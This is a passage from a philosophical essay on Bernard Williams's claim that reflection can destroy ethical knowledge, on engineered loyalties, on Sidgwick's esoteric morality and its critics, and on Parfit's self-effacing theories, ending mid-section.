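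Williams left room for people to change outlooks. He called an outlook a "real option" for a group if they could live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. The outlook of a medieval samurai is not a real option today. But it may already be too late to choose between reflecting and not reflecting. At a 1998 *Seminar with Bernard Williams* in Leuven, the first questioner, André Van de Putte, began from Williams's remark that it is too late to ask "Why reflection?"

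Williams was not arguing that people should be protected from reflection. He compared suppressing it for the sake of traditional knowledge to a woman killing her children because they have disrupted her life, which would not give her the old life back. He also denied that having ethical knowledge is necessarily the best ethical state. Marta has learned a good deal about human nature and history, and she may understand her cousins better than when she could classify them.

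### How this differs from ordinary loss

People often lose knowledge by thinking about it, and nobody finds this paradoxical. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, set out what makes Williams's claim stronger. After reflecting, people find that they cannot make judgements of a certain kind, even though four conditions hold:

- The judgements they are reflecting on are true judgements of that kind.
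- They once made these judgements themselves.
- The judgements were connected in the right way with what made them true, so that they counted as knowledge.
- The people can see that the judgements were connected in this way.

Marta's diary meets all four. Moore compares such cases with more familiar ones. A juggler who thinks about how he juggles may drop the balls, but his knowledge is practical, and some jugglers can think about their hands and keep going. A flustered examinee is about to write "Early Gothic" when she starts to wonder why, and then no longer knows that this is the right answer. She loses knowledge of a fact, but she might steady herself and recover it while still thinking about the question.

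Moore also describes a man who knows how to avoid facing an unpleasant truth about himself, until he notices that he is avoiding it. This knowledge is vulnerable to reflection by its nature, but it is practical knowledge, like the juggler's. Marta has lost knowledge that something was so. Reflection need not have destroyed that knowledge, but since it did, she cannot recover it while she keeps in mind what she has learned.

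As Williams also noted, a cyclist who falls off because he was thinking about his balance has no reason to give up cycling, but Marta's reflections suggest to her that she should judge people in some other way.

### Can she call it knowledge and not share it?

Moore takes one objection from Williams's earlier book on Descartes. Williams argued there that if knowledge is what it is supposed to be, it is knowledge of what is there anyway, whoever is looking. So if two people both have knowledge but make very different judgements, there must be some coherent account of how their judgements fit into one world. To give this account, they have to stand back and reflect on their judgements. It seems to follow that they must be able to keep their knowledge while they reflect, since the reflection is what shows that they have it. In that case reflection could not destroy the knowledge.

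Williams could answer that ethical knowledge is not quite what it seems, and he did say that ethical thought can never be everything it seems. Moore thinks this answer would weaken Williams's position too much. It would undermine either his claim that the villagers have knowledge or his argument about Descartes, since critics could then also question whether knowledge of colours is what it seems.

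Moore prefers to say that one can acknowledge someone's knowledge without sharing it. He compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that cats have four legs uses the word "cats", but someone who says that "cats" has four letters only mentions it. Similarly, Marta can mention the concept of chastity when she explains what the villagers knew and why they were right, without using it to judge anyone.

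He finds the school slang example unhelpful in one respect. The outsider who may not say "Weeds" can call the building something else, and so can know exactly what the pupils know, but Marta has no other word for chastity. Moore refers here to Warren Quinn's *Reflection and the Loss of Moral Knowledge*, another critical discussion of Williams's claim. If a neutral word were available, Hare would be right, and Marta would have lost only a way of expressing disapproval.

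Moore instead offers an analogy with tense. In 1960 people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew this, but we cannot truly make the same judgement now, because we no longer occupy their point of view in time. We can say that nobody had walked on the moon before 1969, but this is not quite what they knew, since their knowledge involved no reference to 1969. Some philosophers would say that no sentence we could use today expresses exactly what they knew.

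Moore discusses the analogy's limits. We can still judge that nobody has ever walked on the moon, although the judgement would now be false, whereas Marta can't even sincerely judge that her cousin is unchaste. A larger difference is that time moves us away from 1960 whatever we do, but we need an explanation of why reflection keeps Marta from going back. The analogy shows how someone can recognise knowledge she no longer shares, but not why she cannot recover it.

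On this last point Moore is more sceptical of Williams and offers only a partial defence. He notes that people long took the concepts of Euclidean geometry to describe physical space, and that if physicists dropped these concepts completely, mathematicians could still revive them as pure theory. Nobody can revive a thick concept in that way, because using it means taking on practical commitments. Moore also imagines people who sort one another by a concept because they think it matches a genetic difference. Once they learn that there is no such difference, it is hard to see how they could regain enough confidence in the distinction to draw it again.

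It remains unclear what kind of impossibility this is. Marta may merely be unable to go back, as someone might be unable to enjoy a food that once made him ill. Or it may be that nothing she could do while remembering what she has learned would count as using the concept with confidence. Williams needs something closer to the second kind, and Moore says only that accepting it would not be absurd.

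### The critics

Moore argued against Williams's claim in 1991 but later defended it. He lists Simon Blackburn, John McDowell, Hilary Putnam and J. E. J. Altham among those who disagree with it. The first three each hold a wider philosophical position that makes the claim hard for them to accept.

Blackburn holds that when we call an ethical judgement knowledge, we express confidence that no improvement in our outlook would overturn it. If Marta thinks that her outlook improved when she dropped the concept of chastity, she can hardly express that confidence in her old judgements. Williams could reply that nothing has overturned them. Marta has stopped asking which cousin was chaste, but she has not discovered that her old answer was wrong, and she would still correct a historian who mixed the two up. This reply seems good, but it works only if her old judgements made no claim about what her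 cousins deserved.

McDowell has argued in several papers that we should not expect to explain ethical agreement from a standpoint outside ethics. If people agree that an act is cruel, part of the explanation may be that it was cruel and that their upbringing taught them to notice cruelty. Such reflection uses ethical concepts and can strengthen them. It works well for cruelty because we still use that concept, but it is less help with chastity, since someone who has given up the concept cannot use it to explain why the villagers agreed.

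Putnam, in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, attacks the contrast between ethics and science behind Williams's argument. Williams thought that scientists might agree on a description of the world that does not depend on any particular point of view, and that its truth might explain their agreement. He expected nothing similar in ethics. Putnam describes him as recommending a materialist view of the world while recognising that nobody can reduce the intentional, such as what a belief is about, to something non-intentional. That raises a doubt about whether a description free of every point of view could explain anybody's beliefs, including those of scientists. Williams had conceded that such explanations might always depend partly on a human point of view, but he thought that his contrast survived. Even if it doesn't, Marta may still have lost her concept in the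 way he described, because the example needs only a difference between chastity and colour.

Moore's later essay, *More on Williams on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection* (2024), again defends Williams's claim against the charge of incoherence, using the idea that people have ethical knowledge from a point of view. This helps against anyone who thinks it contradictory to call a belief knowledge while being unable to hold it, but does less to persuade someone who thinks the villagers' judgements were false from the beginning.

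### Confidence

Williams asked what, if not certainty, holds together the ethical outlooks that survive reflection. He rejected the idea that people could restore their convictions by finding something to be certain about, because they disagree about what that would be. He also rejected the idea that people decide on their convictions. Someone who is uncertain about ethics is uncertain what to decide, and a conviction has to come to her in some way she does not control.

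Williams's own answer was confidence. It is mainly a feature of societies, although individuals have it too, and it depends on upbringing, institutions and public discussion. A teacher who learns that other societies tolerate a little cheating can still call it dishonest, without refuting anyone, if her colleagues and pupils use the word the same way and it still serves its purpose when they discuss it. Williams thought philosophers could not tell people how to produce confidence, though argument could affect it. He also regarded it as only one good among others. Trying to create it by suppressing argument would probably fail, and would sacrifice other goods.

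Altham called his essay on Williams "Reflection and Confidence", and the two are in tension. If the teacher reflects and remains confident, she keeps her concept and with it her knowledge. This suggests that people lose ethical knowledge by losing confidence, and that reflection matters only when it causes that loss. Williams could accept this, since he claimed only that reflection *can* destroy knowledge. According to Moore, Williams described the loss in replies to his critics as people giving up a concept, losing hold of it or drifting away from it, and he thought that modern societies had done at least one of these with chastity within the past two centuries.

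A skilled engineer might also produce confidence, and Williams considered an extreme example. Martians threaten to destroy the planet unless human beings agree on a certain form of ethical life, and after a couple of generations, perhaps with the help of Martian technology, they do. To maintain the agreement, the Martians would have to remind people of the threat, destroy their power to reflect, or supply a powerful myth. But Williams added that if the system could run satisfactorily without any of these measures, the Martians would have given human beings a satisfactory way of life. It would be satisfactory because people could live in it stably and reflectively, not because they were forced into it.

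Williams thought a way of life should be judged by whether people can go on living it when they think about it, so engineering alone does not make it defective. His wider demand that social institutions be open to understanding rests on a similar thought. But he also advised against engineering the outlook of distant generations. If we gained more power over what they will value, he thought we should use it only to pass on free inquiry and the habit of reflection. This advice is for people who might do such engineering, so someone who finds that her own values were engineered can't infer from it that she should give them up.

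### Judgements of betrayal and comradeship

A loyal person uses many thick concepts. In *What are Thick Concepts?*, Eklund (2011) mentions treachery, promise, courage and gratitude among those that philosophers have regarded as thick, and one could add desertion, comradeship and letting the side down.

Suppose a woman served for ten years in a regiment with a strong sense of comradeship. She once judged that a corporal had let his comrades down, because he reported sick before a march when he was fit and the others had to carry his load. Years after leaving, she reads in an archive that a committee designed the regiment's customs to make soldiers reluctant to retreat. Nobody had told her anything false about the customs. After thinking it over for several months, she finds that she can no longer speak of letting comrades down, because the phrase now seems to her to belong to the committee.

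Her judgement about the corporal was still good. He was fit, he lied, and others suffered for it. If he had had a fever, she would have judged him differently. On Williams's account, she knew then that he had let his comrades down, even though she can no longer say so in her own voice. She would be wrong to conclude from the archive that she had never been able to tell a good comrade from a bad one.

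In the staged rescue, unlike in Marta's case, the recruit keeps the relevant concept, gratitude, when she learns about the rope. Marta's old judgements were still true after she lost her concept, but the recruit's judgement that she owed the commander gratitude was never true, so disclosure does not destroy any knowledge of what she owed him. Disclosure gives her ethical knowledge, because she can now use a concept she has always had to judge correctly that he betrayed her trust.

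The devoted man's belief fails another condition for knowledge, because it does not track the truth. Even if "visionary" is a thick concept and the founder is in fact a visionary, the hypnotist would have given the man the same belief if the founder had been a fool. If the man stops believing it when he hears about the session, he loses a true belief, but not knowledge.

Many engineered loyalties will be harder to classify because they involve a false belief that may or may not be part of a judgement. The employees of a firm might call one another "founders' people", think it shameful for one of them to join a rival, and believe that the founders chose each of them personally, when in fact a recruitment agency did. If "founders' people" means people whom the founders chose, then every judgement that someone is one of them is false, much like the claim about the curse. But the phrase may mean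 people who stay late to help a colleague and never take credit for another's work. Then the employees can know who is one of the founders' people, and their false belief only explains why they care about the distinction. They may stop caring when they hear about the agency, and only in that case will they have lost knowledge in the way Williams described.

One could ask the employees whether a colleague who was as helpful and modest as the rest would still be one of them if they learned that the agency had chosen her by mistake. If they would exclude her, then her selection was part of what they meant; otherwise it was not.

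Williams's claim therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion. If someone would stop making certain judgements on learning the origin of her loyalty, it does not follow that those judgements were false or that she did not know them to be true. The claim leaves open whether the loyalty was worth having, since the woman in the regiment could know exactly who had let the side down in a war that nobody should have fought. It also leaves open whether she should have left earlier and whether the committee wronged her by keeping quiet.

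Williams's claim is also about concepts, and people often end a loyalty without giving up any concept. Someone who leaves a friend or a commander usually still speaks of betrayal and gratitude. The loss Williams described is more likely when a person leaves a regiment, a church or a party where she learned a whole vocabulary for judging people, and then finds that she cannot use it anywhere else.

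## Sidgwick's secret morality and Williams's demand for transparency

The committee that designed the regiment's customs never told the soldiers what the customs were for. Its members might defend their silence by saying that the regiment held together, that fewer soldiers died in panicked retreats, and that revealing the purpose would have undone these benefits. A utilitarian, who thinks that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, has to take this defence seriously.

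In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) argued that an act that would otherwise be wrong can sometimes be right if it is done in secret, and he concluded that it is better for most people not to know this. Williams hoped for a society whose ethical institutions did not depend on such secrets.

### Exceptions that everyone may know about

Sidgwick raises the issue when he discusses exceptions to moral rules. Truthfulness and promise-keeping generally make people happier, but a utilitarian will sometimes expect better results from a lie or a broken promise.

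Some exceptions to moral rules need no secrecy. Suppose someone asks a man how he voted in a secret ballot, and he lies. Lies usually do harm by misleading the hearer and by making people trust each other less. In this case it is useful to mislead the questioner, and if people distrusted what others said about their votes, the ballot would be more secret. The man's reasons apply to every voter, so he is really proposing a more complicated rule about lying, and he can want everyone to follow it.

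Other exceptions are harmless only as long as few people make them, just as a bridge that safely carries a single traveller might collapse under an army. Sidgwick thought that society might need most people to keep some rules of conduct but gain a little if a few people broke them. Someone who breaks such a rule cannot want everyone to break it. He can only say that anyone may break it if they believe few others will.

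### Celibacy and lying

Sidgwick's two examples are celibacy and lying. If everyone refused to have children, humanity would die out, and Sidgwick thought this would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. Yet people can openly agree that anyone may stay celibate, because the wish to marry does not depend on believing that one ought to, so about as many people will still marry after hearing that celibacy is permissible.

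According to Sidgwick, lying is different because a moral sentiment restrains it. That sentiment includes the conviction that lying is wrong for everyone in similar circumstances. Nobody can keep this conviction while approving of a particular lie, unless the case differs in some relevant way, and the liar's lack of scruples is not enough. Sidgwick expected the sentiment to "decay and vanish" if everyone recognised that people may lie when they like. An occasional lie would then no longer be harmless, since it was harmless only because most people told the truth.

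Making a fact widely known therefore threatens a practice when the fact contradicts a belief that keeps people in the practice. Imagine an office where everyone stays until seven. Some stay because they enjoy the work, while others would like to go home but think it unfair to leave before their colleagues. The manager has privately told two employees they can go at five whenever they please. If this comes out, those who enjoy the work will probably carry on as before, but the others will no longer think it unfair to leave. They might still stay if the two had been going home to nurse a dying parent, because that exemption fits their idea of fairness.

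Sidgwick's reasoning about knowledge of exceptions also applies to knowledge of origins. Soldiers' fondness for one another resembles the wish to marry, and it may last even after they learn that a committee encouraged it. But they will stop believing that nobody in the regiment gets special treatment once they learn that somebody does. Sidgwick may have been too confident about the psychology, though. A woman who learned as a child to blush at her own lies may keep blushing long after deciding that they do no harm.

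### Keeping the secret secret

In a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie while wanting others in the same position to tell the truth, because he would have no reason to expect them to act differently from him. In society as it is, one person's lie may not make people in general less truthful, but Sidgwick thought that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure of this. He expected doubts to arise more often in practice about exceptions for unusual circumstances, or for people whose exceptional intellect, temperament or character would let them follow a complicated rule that others would misapply.

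The utilitarian must then consider who will hear his advice or see his example. Sidgwick drew four conclusions:

1. It may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly.
2. It may be right to teach one group of people openly what it would be wrong to teach another.
3. It may be right to do something in comparative secrecy that it would be wrong to do in front of everyone.
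4. If one can expect perfect secrecy, it may even be right to do something that it would be wrong to recommend by private advice or example.

Sidgwick admitted that these conclusions are paradoxical. Most people think that an act that would be bad if done openly is no better if done secretly. He thought it useful for them to keep thinking so, because disapproval restrains people only if others find out what they have done, and because concealing things damages a person's habit of truthfulness. So he concluded that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay "comparatively secret", as should the doctrine that an esoteric morality is useful. If the few could not keep these views hidden, he thought it might be best for the public to reject them.

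Here Sidgwick applies to an opinion the same reasoning he had applied to an act. Suppose a doctor sometimes tells dying patients that they are getting better. Her patients must not know that she is lying, or her words will not comfort them. They also must not know that she approves of such lies, or they would discount every cheerful thing she says. If she and her colleagues have agreed to hide this opinion, the patients should not find out about the agreement either. Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on publicity, called this "conspiratorial utilitarianism" because the enlightened few also hide the fact that they have suppressed the belief in utilitarianism.

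Sidgwick accepted that it may be best for one person to do something and for others to blame him for it. Most people think rebellion is sometimes necessary, but also that governments should always resist it and severely punish the leaders when it fails. Sidgwick thought this punishment needs the support of a public that believes the rebels did wrong, not merely that they misjudged their chances. So a utilitarian might join a justified rebellion and still have reason not to weaken the loyalty of those who will condemn him for it.

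Sidgwick regarded such conflicts of opinion as an evil, and he thought the whole "swarm of perplexities and paradoxes" would vanish in a community of enlightened utilitarians. The philosopher Adrian Piper disagreed. According to the encyclopedia entry, she argued that people in such a community would know that others kept promises only when doing so produced the best results. They could not predict what anyone would do, so they would find it hard to plan together, and even they might be better off with some secrecy.

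### Government House utilitarianism

Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. The name suggests a small group that decides what everyone else should believe and whose rule works partly because everyone else misunderstands it. Williams described the outlook as "indifferent to the values of social transparency". He added that the outlook was now likely to do better in practice than as an openly stated theory, and that its supporters presumably had no reason to regret this.

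Williams hoped for transparency, by which he meant that the working of a society's ethical institutions should not depend on its members misunderstanding how those institutions work. He associated this hope with liberal theories of the social contract, and thought Marxist criticism of ideology implied it too.

The hope does not require everyone to understand everything. On one hospital ward, a computer assigns weekend shifts by a formula the nurses have never read but would accept if they did. On another, the nurses believe the manager draws lots, when she actually gives the worst shifts to whoever is least likely to complain. Neither group knows how its rota works, but only the second rota depends on the nurses' ignorance.

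Williams thought that later utilitarians had moved Sidgwick's problem inside the individual. Hare, for example, distinguished the time of action, when people should follow their ordinary commitments, from a "cool hour" in which they assess those commitments as utilitarians. A man might be devoted to his friend in the evening and ask himself the next morning whether the devotion does enough good. Williams doubted that anyone could keep the two ways of thinking apart. In the evening the man sees a person who needs help, and in the morning he sees his own readiness to help as a useful disposition. To stop the second thought from weakening his devotion, he would need some kind of willed forgetting to separate the two, as class barriers did for Sidgwick. Williams gave Sidgwick credit for at least saying who was supposed to hold the theory.

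A utilitarian may ask what is wrong with misunderstanding if it makes people happier. Williams replied that an explanation can itself be a criticism, because it can reveal that a practice is not what people take it to be. He did not try to support this reply with a more basic principle. The nurses on the second ward can object to the rota without a theory of justice once they find out how the manager draws it up.

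### Whether the hope fits what Williams said about reflection

Williams also argued that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. If understanding a way of life can make people lose something valuable, it may seem odd to hope for institutions that can withstand being understood. He thought modern people have too few ethical ideas and need to cherish as many as they can, and transparency could easily leave them with fewer.

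However, the hope and the claim about knowledge partly concern different cases. The customs of Marta's village depended on the mistaken belief that a single lapse ruins a person's character for good. People in a village without that belief might lose confidence in the concept of chastity only because they heard how other people live. Until then they were ignorant of the alternatives, but they did not misunderstand how their own customs worked. Their customs could therefore satisfy Williams's hope as he stated it, and reflection could still destroy what they knew.

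Williams's two claims are compatible even where both apply. An institution can be worse for depending on a misunderstanding, and people can still lose something when it collapses. The claims would conflict only if Williams thought that truthfulness never led to any loss, and he didn't think this.

He did not say how to weigh the loss in each case, but it probably matters whether anyone is maintaining the misunderstanding. Williams described racist and sexist prejudices as beliefs that people usually protect from reflection because holding them serves their interests. When someone has engineered a loyalty, a person other than the one who holds it may be protecting it from reflection, for his own benefit. Marta's neighbours had never asked certain questions, whereas the manager on the second ward has to keep the nurses from finding out the answer to theirs.

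### A defence of esoteric morality

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) defend Sidgwick in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of a paper they published in English in 2010, and offer an example for each of his four conclusions. They argue that consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, is coherent only if it allows for esoteric morality.

Their first example is about charity. Suppose well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can spare, but a public appeal for that much would make most of them cynical about morality. An appeal for a tenth of their income would raise more. A consequentialist should then publicly recommend a tenth, give more himself, and say what he really thinks only to the rare person who would act on it.

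For the second, they imagine an officer who trains a few carefully chosen people to break terrorists psychologically and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. They leave open whether anyone with such training could use it only when it was justified.

The third case is closest to loyalty. A soldier with two small children has deserted, and the penalty is life imprisonment. Only one or two trustworthy people know about the desertion. The general gives him duties behind the lines, orders him to tell nobody, and has the records destroyed. If other soldiers learned that fathers of young children could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the general may be right to spare the man, but only if nobody finds out. Some of the other soldiers may stand firm because they love their country, and the secret doesn't affect that reason. Others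 may stand firm because they believe everyone bears the same risk under the same rules. That belief is now slightly false, although the general has done nothing to them except keep quiet.

The fourth case is a familiar objection to consequentialism. A surgeon could kill one patient during a difficult operation, make it look like an accident, and use the organs to save four others. The two philosophers accept that this would be right if secrecy were perfect and the surgeon could never be tempted to do it again. They think it seems so clearly wrong because these conditions almost never hold, and because patients who knew that doctors might do this would avoid hospitals. In practice they would advise doctors, even in private, never to consider it. A critic may answer that she objects to the killing of the patient, who dies whether or not anyone finds out, rather than to the loss of public confidence.

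They also reply to philosophers, such as Bernard Gert, who make publicity part of the definition of morality. Gert described morality as a public system that everyone subject to it understands. Their reply is that a definition can't settle whether an act can be right if kept secret but wrong if made public, because that is a moral question. This seems correct, though critics can still argue that such acts are wrong even when kept secret.

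Hooker holds that people should follow the code whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. In *Ideal Code, Real World*, he rejected Sidgwick's position as paternalistic and duplicitous, even if it did the most good. He imagined a world with a million people who can grasp only very simple rules and one genius who could do more good by following complicated ones. According to Hooker, the genius should follow the simple rules too, unless this would lead to disaster.

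In reply, de Lazari-Radek and Singer put the genius in an army. The other soldiers are bad at judging danger, so their officers have taught them to stay at their posts until ordered to retreat. The genius sees correctly that resistance is hopeless, and he runs. If he tells a television reporter that people may leave their posts to avoid a disaster, soldiers everywhere will start expecting disasters and leaving their posts, and the country will fall. So Hooker's exception seems to require the genius to lie about his reasons.

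Hooker answered them in "Publicity in Morality" (2010) by defending the idea that moral rules must be suitable for people to acknowledge publicly, teach, and use to justify their conduct to others. A defender of that idea might say that everyone could know the general rule permitting lies to prevent disasters, even if nobody could know about a particular lie. This works for most emergencies but not for the genius, because his fellow soldiers would misuse the general rule as soon as they heard it.

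Yet de Lazari-Radek and Singer think that consequentialists should nearly always favour openness. People need a shared code in order to trust one another, and children learn morality in public. Officials who cannot discuss a policy with the people it affects tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits officials is best for everyone. They think this is the real force of the colonial comparison. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also point out that most people want others to be honest with them. If your friends secretly exaggerate their praise of your work, you don't get what you wanted, even if you never find out. Someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is good in itself can say that this makes your life worse. Sidgwick could not, since he thought that only states of consciousness have value in themselves.

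They end by acknowledging that it is paradoxical to defend esoteric morality in print, and they tell readers that it is good for people to feel reluctant to accept it. This makes the reluctance hard to interpret. It may be a useful reaction to a true doctrine, as they think, but we would also expect it if the doctrine were false.

### Cholbi on burdens

Cholbi (2021) argues in *What's wrong with esoteric morality* that critics have often found this objection persuasive without explaining why. He does not count theories that merely recommend shortcuts as esoteric. A utilitarian who follows a rule of thumb to save time can still know why the rule is a good one.

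Cholbi rejects several familiar objections to esoteric morality. Some critics object that it involves deception, but a consequentialist can reply that deception is usually, though not always, wrong. Others object that it is unfair to judge people by standards they have never heard of, but the consequentialist need not blame them. Someone taught never to lie may refuse to lie even to save an innocent life, and one can think he did the wrong thing without holding it against him. Against the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford's view that people must never suppress evidence that bears on their beliefs, Cholbi argues that other moral considerations, such as privacy, can outweigh any duty to seek or share evidence.

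Cholbi's own objection concerns how anyone could know that an esoteric theory is justified. A moral theory assigns people benefits and burdens, and its defenders must show that these are acceptable. How heavy a burden is depends partly on how it feels, which the person bearing it usually knows best. Someone who has never watched a companion die in combat cannot fully judge how heavy that burden is for a soldier. The soldier's testimony can be wrong, much as Dickens's Scrooge was wrong to think ordinary decency too great a burden. But it counts as evidence unless someone gives a reason to discount it, so a theorist who never consults the people affected lacks necessary evidence.

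One reply is that the enlightened few could ask everyone about their burdens and then choose a theory in secret. Cholbi answers that the parts of a theory must be judged together. If people find its burdens unacceptable, the mistake may lie anywhere in the theory, and if they accept a burden, it may be because they approve of the rest. The few would therefore need a reason to rely on people's testimony about burdens but ignore their other opinions. This step is weaker than the one before it, because the few could say that people have special knowledge only of their own burdens. A drug company similarly relies on patients to say how much a side effect hurts without asking them to check its statistics.

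Cholbi's objection is stronger when someone has engineered the loyalty. Suppose the commander asks the recruit how she finds her posting in the far north, and she says it is hard but a fair return for her life. Her answer is honest, but she misunderstands the burden. She is actually spending several winters in the north for a man who staged an accident, and he cannot learn whether she would accept that unless he tells her about the rope.

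### A society of two

The commander and the recruit are like a colony with one governor and one subject. Williams hoped that institutions would not depend on their members misunderstanding them. This relationship is not an institution, but it does depend on the recruit misunderstanding it. It also needs Sidgwick's double secrecy. The commander has to hide both what he did to the rope and his opinion that staging a rescue can be justified, because a soldier who knew of that opinion would start to wonder whether the rescue at the river was staged.

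Many of the utilitarian reasons for openness are weaker here. There is no public morality for the commander to weaken, and only the sergeant could expose him. If the commander looks after the recruit well and she is happy serving under him, it may be hard to show that his deception does more harm than good. Someone who still thinks he wronged her needs an objection that does not depend on the results.

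Christine Korsgaard, in "The Right to Lie" (1986), and Onora O'Neill, in "Between Consenting Adults" (1985), developed one from Kant. Korsgaard argued that the victim of a deception cannot assent to it, because she does not know what the other person is doing. If a man borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep, the lender agrees to make a loan, but she cannot agree to what is really happening, which is that he is taking her money for good. If she sees through the promise and gives him the money anyway, she is making a gift, and he has not deceived her.

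On this view, what matters is whether she had a real chance to consent or refuse, not whether she would have agreed if he had asked. O'Neill took this position but applied it only to the more fundamental features of a proposal, since nobody can consent to every detail.

The recruit might have agreed to take part in a dangerous exercise, but she could not have agreed to this one. If the commander had told her he was going to loosen her rope so that she would be grateful when he saved her, she would have had nothing to be grateful for. He wronged her at the river, before she had any loyalty to him, and he would have wronged her just as much if she had thanked him politely and never thought about it again. He goes on wronging her whenever he asks for a sacrifice and lets her misunderstand why she is willing to make it. Even if she forgives him when she finds out, that does not mean she consented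 at the time.

The fault in her loyalty is separate from the wrong he did her at the river, because the fault concerns her reasons. Her reason would also have been false if she had credited the wrong man with her rescue without anyone deceiving her. If she has since found better reasons for her loyalty, they do not undo the wrong he did.

The two are harder to separate when the deceiver is also the object of the loyalty. Loyalty to the commander involves trusting him, and the deception is evidence that he does not deserve trust. She could reasonably leave because of what the deception reveals about him, but she would have the same reason to leave if she discovered that he had deceived another soldier in the same way.

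### The arranged friendship

The colleague who arranged the friendship engineered an attachment between other people rather than to himself. He told no lies, but the friends could not agree to a plan they had not heard of. Whether he wronged them depends partly on whether the plan needed their ignorance. He could have told them beforehand that he thought they would get on and had seated them together. They might have felt awkward until the interval, but they could still have become friends. He kept quiet for convenience, whereas the commander's plan needed secrecy to work.

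Suppose one of the friends had asked the colleague whether he had chosen the seats, and he had said that the box office assigned them. He would have deceived her, and she could reasonably be annoyed with him. But the friendship would still rest on what the friends had done for each other, so he could wrong her without making the friendship defective.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose the colleague had told them both about the plan and they had agreed to it, but in the noise of the interval she misheard her neighbour and thought that he, like her, had lost his mother as a child. If she was fond of him mainly because of this belief, her affection had a false ground, even though the colleague had been open and nobody had lied.

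The proud friend's attachment has good grounds, but she would still end it if she learned about the seating plan. She might say that she would have sat somewhere else if anyone had told her. If the colleague guessed this and kept quiet so that she could not refuse, he did her a small wrong of the kind that Korsgaard and O'Neill describe. She has a complaint against him, but not against the man in the next seat, who did not know about the plan either.

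## Parfit on theories that tell us not to believe them

Sidgwick thought it might be best if most people rejected utilitarianism while an enlightened few went on believing it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked whether a theory could be true even if nobody ought to believe it. He thought a theory of rationality could be, because whether a belief would do good is a different question from whether it is true. He thought the answer for moral theories depended on what morality is.

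Loyalties raise a similar question. Someone may have had an excellent reason to make another person loyal, and an equally good reason to keep quiet about having done so. Judging by Parfit's arguments, it would be a mistake to count the first reason in favour of the loyalty, or to count the secrecy against it.

### Aims that people achieve less well by pursuing them

Parfit began with the self-interest theory of rationality, which holds that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. It implies that he has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself and acts irrationally if he does what he believes will be worse for himself.

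A theory is indirectly self-defeating for someone if trying to achieve the aim it gives him makes him achieve it less well. Parfit set aside cases of mere incompetence, such as a thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and keeps getting caught. He was interested in a man who never does anything worse for himself than something else he could have done, but whose life goes worse because he has this disposition. Parfit called such a person "never self-denying".

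Suppose this man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. A stranger stops, and he promises her a large reward if she drives him home, where he keeps his money. He knows that he will not pay, because once he is home he would only lose by paying her. But he blushes whenever he lies, so she can see that he is lying and drives away. If he had been willing to keep a promise even when doing so was worse for him, she would have driven him home.

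Another example is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books. She often works until she collapses and is then depressed for a while. She thinks only happiness makes a life go well, so she believes working this hard is bad for her. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall.

Parfit denied that such cases show the self-interest theory failing in its own terms. The theory implies that Kate should keep whatever desires make her life go best, including the one that wears her out, and that the stranded driver should become trustworthy if he can. If a doctor advises a patient to move to a healthier climate, and the patient stays and dies, the advice is not at fault.

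The theory still has the odd consequence that Kate acts irrationally whenever she overworks, yet it would also be irrational for her to get rid of the desire that makes her do it. Parfit argued that any plausible theory has consequences like this, using a case based on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. If he opens it, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that they cannot describe his car to the police. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and he begs the robber to shoot. Threats are now useless, so the robber can only run. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man says and does under its influence is not. Parfit called this "rational irrationality".

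### From self-defeat to self-effacement

People may be unable to change their dispositions without changing their beliefs. Perhaps the stranded driver could become trustworthy only if he believed it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him. The self-interest theory would then imply that he should acquire a belief that contradicts it. If the theory implied that everybody should stop believing it, it would be self-effacing. Parfit thought it might become so if lie detectors became so good that nobody could deceive anyone. People who changed their beliefs for this reason would have to forget having done so, like Parfit's patient after his visit to the hypnotist.

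Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes self-defeat from self-effacement. A theory is self-defeating if people who accept it achieve its aim less well than they would if they accepted something else. It is self-effacing if it therefore requires people to accept something else. Whether self-defeat discredits a theory is a separate question from whether a self-effacing theory is acceptable.

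Sauchelli's *Introduction to the Collection*, a guide to essays on Parfit's book, describes both the self-interest theory and consequentialism as self-effacing. Parfit said only that they might be, and he doubted that consequentialism was. But he argued that being self-effacing would not refute the self-interest theory. If we pretend that theories have aims, he wrote, a theory's aim is to be true, not to be believed. We may hope that the best theory is one we should believe, because otherwise the truth would be "depressingly convoluted", but that hope is no evidence that the truth is simple. He thought that being self-effacing would not refute consequentialism either, if moral theories can be straightforwardly true, but he did not claim this for every view of morality.

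He also imagined that Satan knows which moral theory is best and makes belief in it have bad effects by that theory's own standard. If the best theory forbids deceit, for example, Satan makes its believers more deceitful. People would then do better not to believe the theory, even though it would still be the best one.

Satan's interference does not undermine the theory because the bad effects do not come from doing what the theory requires. When they do, the theory is directly self-defeating, and Parfit thought that this might refute it. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, considers it one of Parfit's most interesting results that common-sense morality is at greater risk of this than consequentialism. Common-sense morality holds that parents have special duties to their own children. Suppose every parent at a puppet show lifts his child up to give her a better view. Each has done what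 he thought he owed his own child, but no child sees any better than before, and every parent's arms ache.

### My Slavery

Some philosophers hoped to use self-effacement to defend morality. They argued that if even the self-interest theory implies that we should believe it rational to keep our promises even when doing so would be worse for us, then this belief must be justified. Moral reasons would then be stronger than self-interested ones, which would solve what Sidgwick called "the profoundest problem of Ethics".

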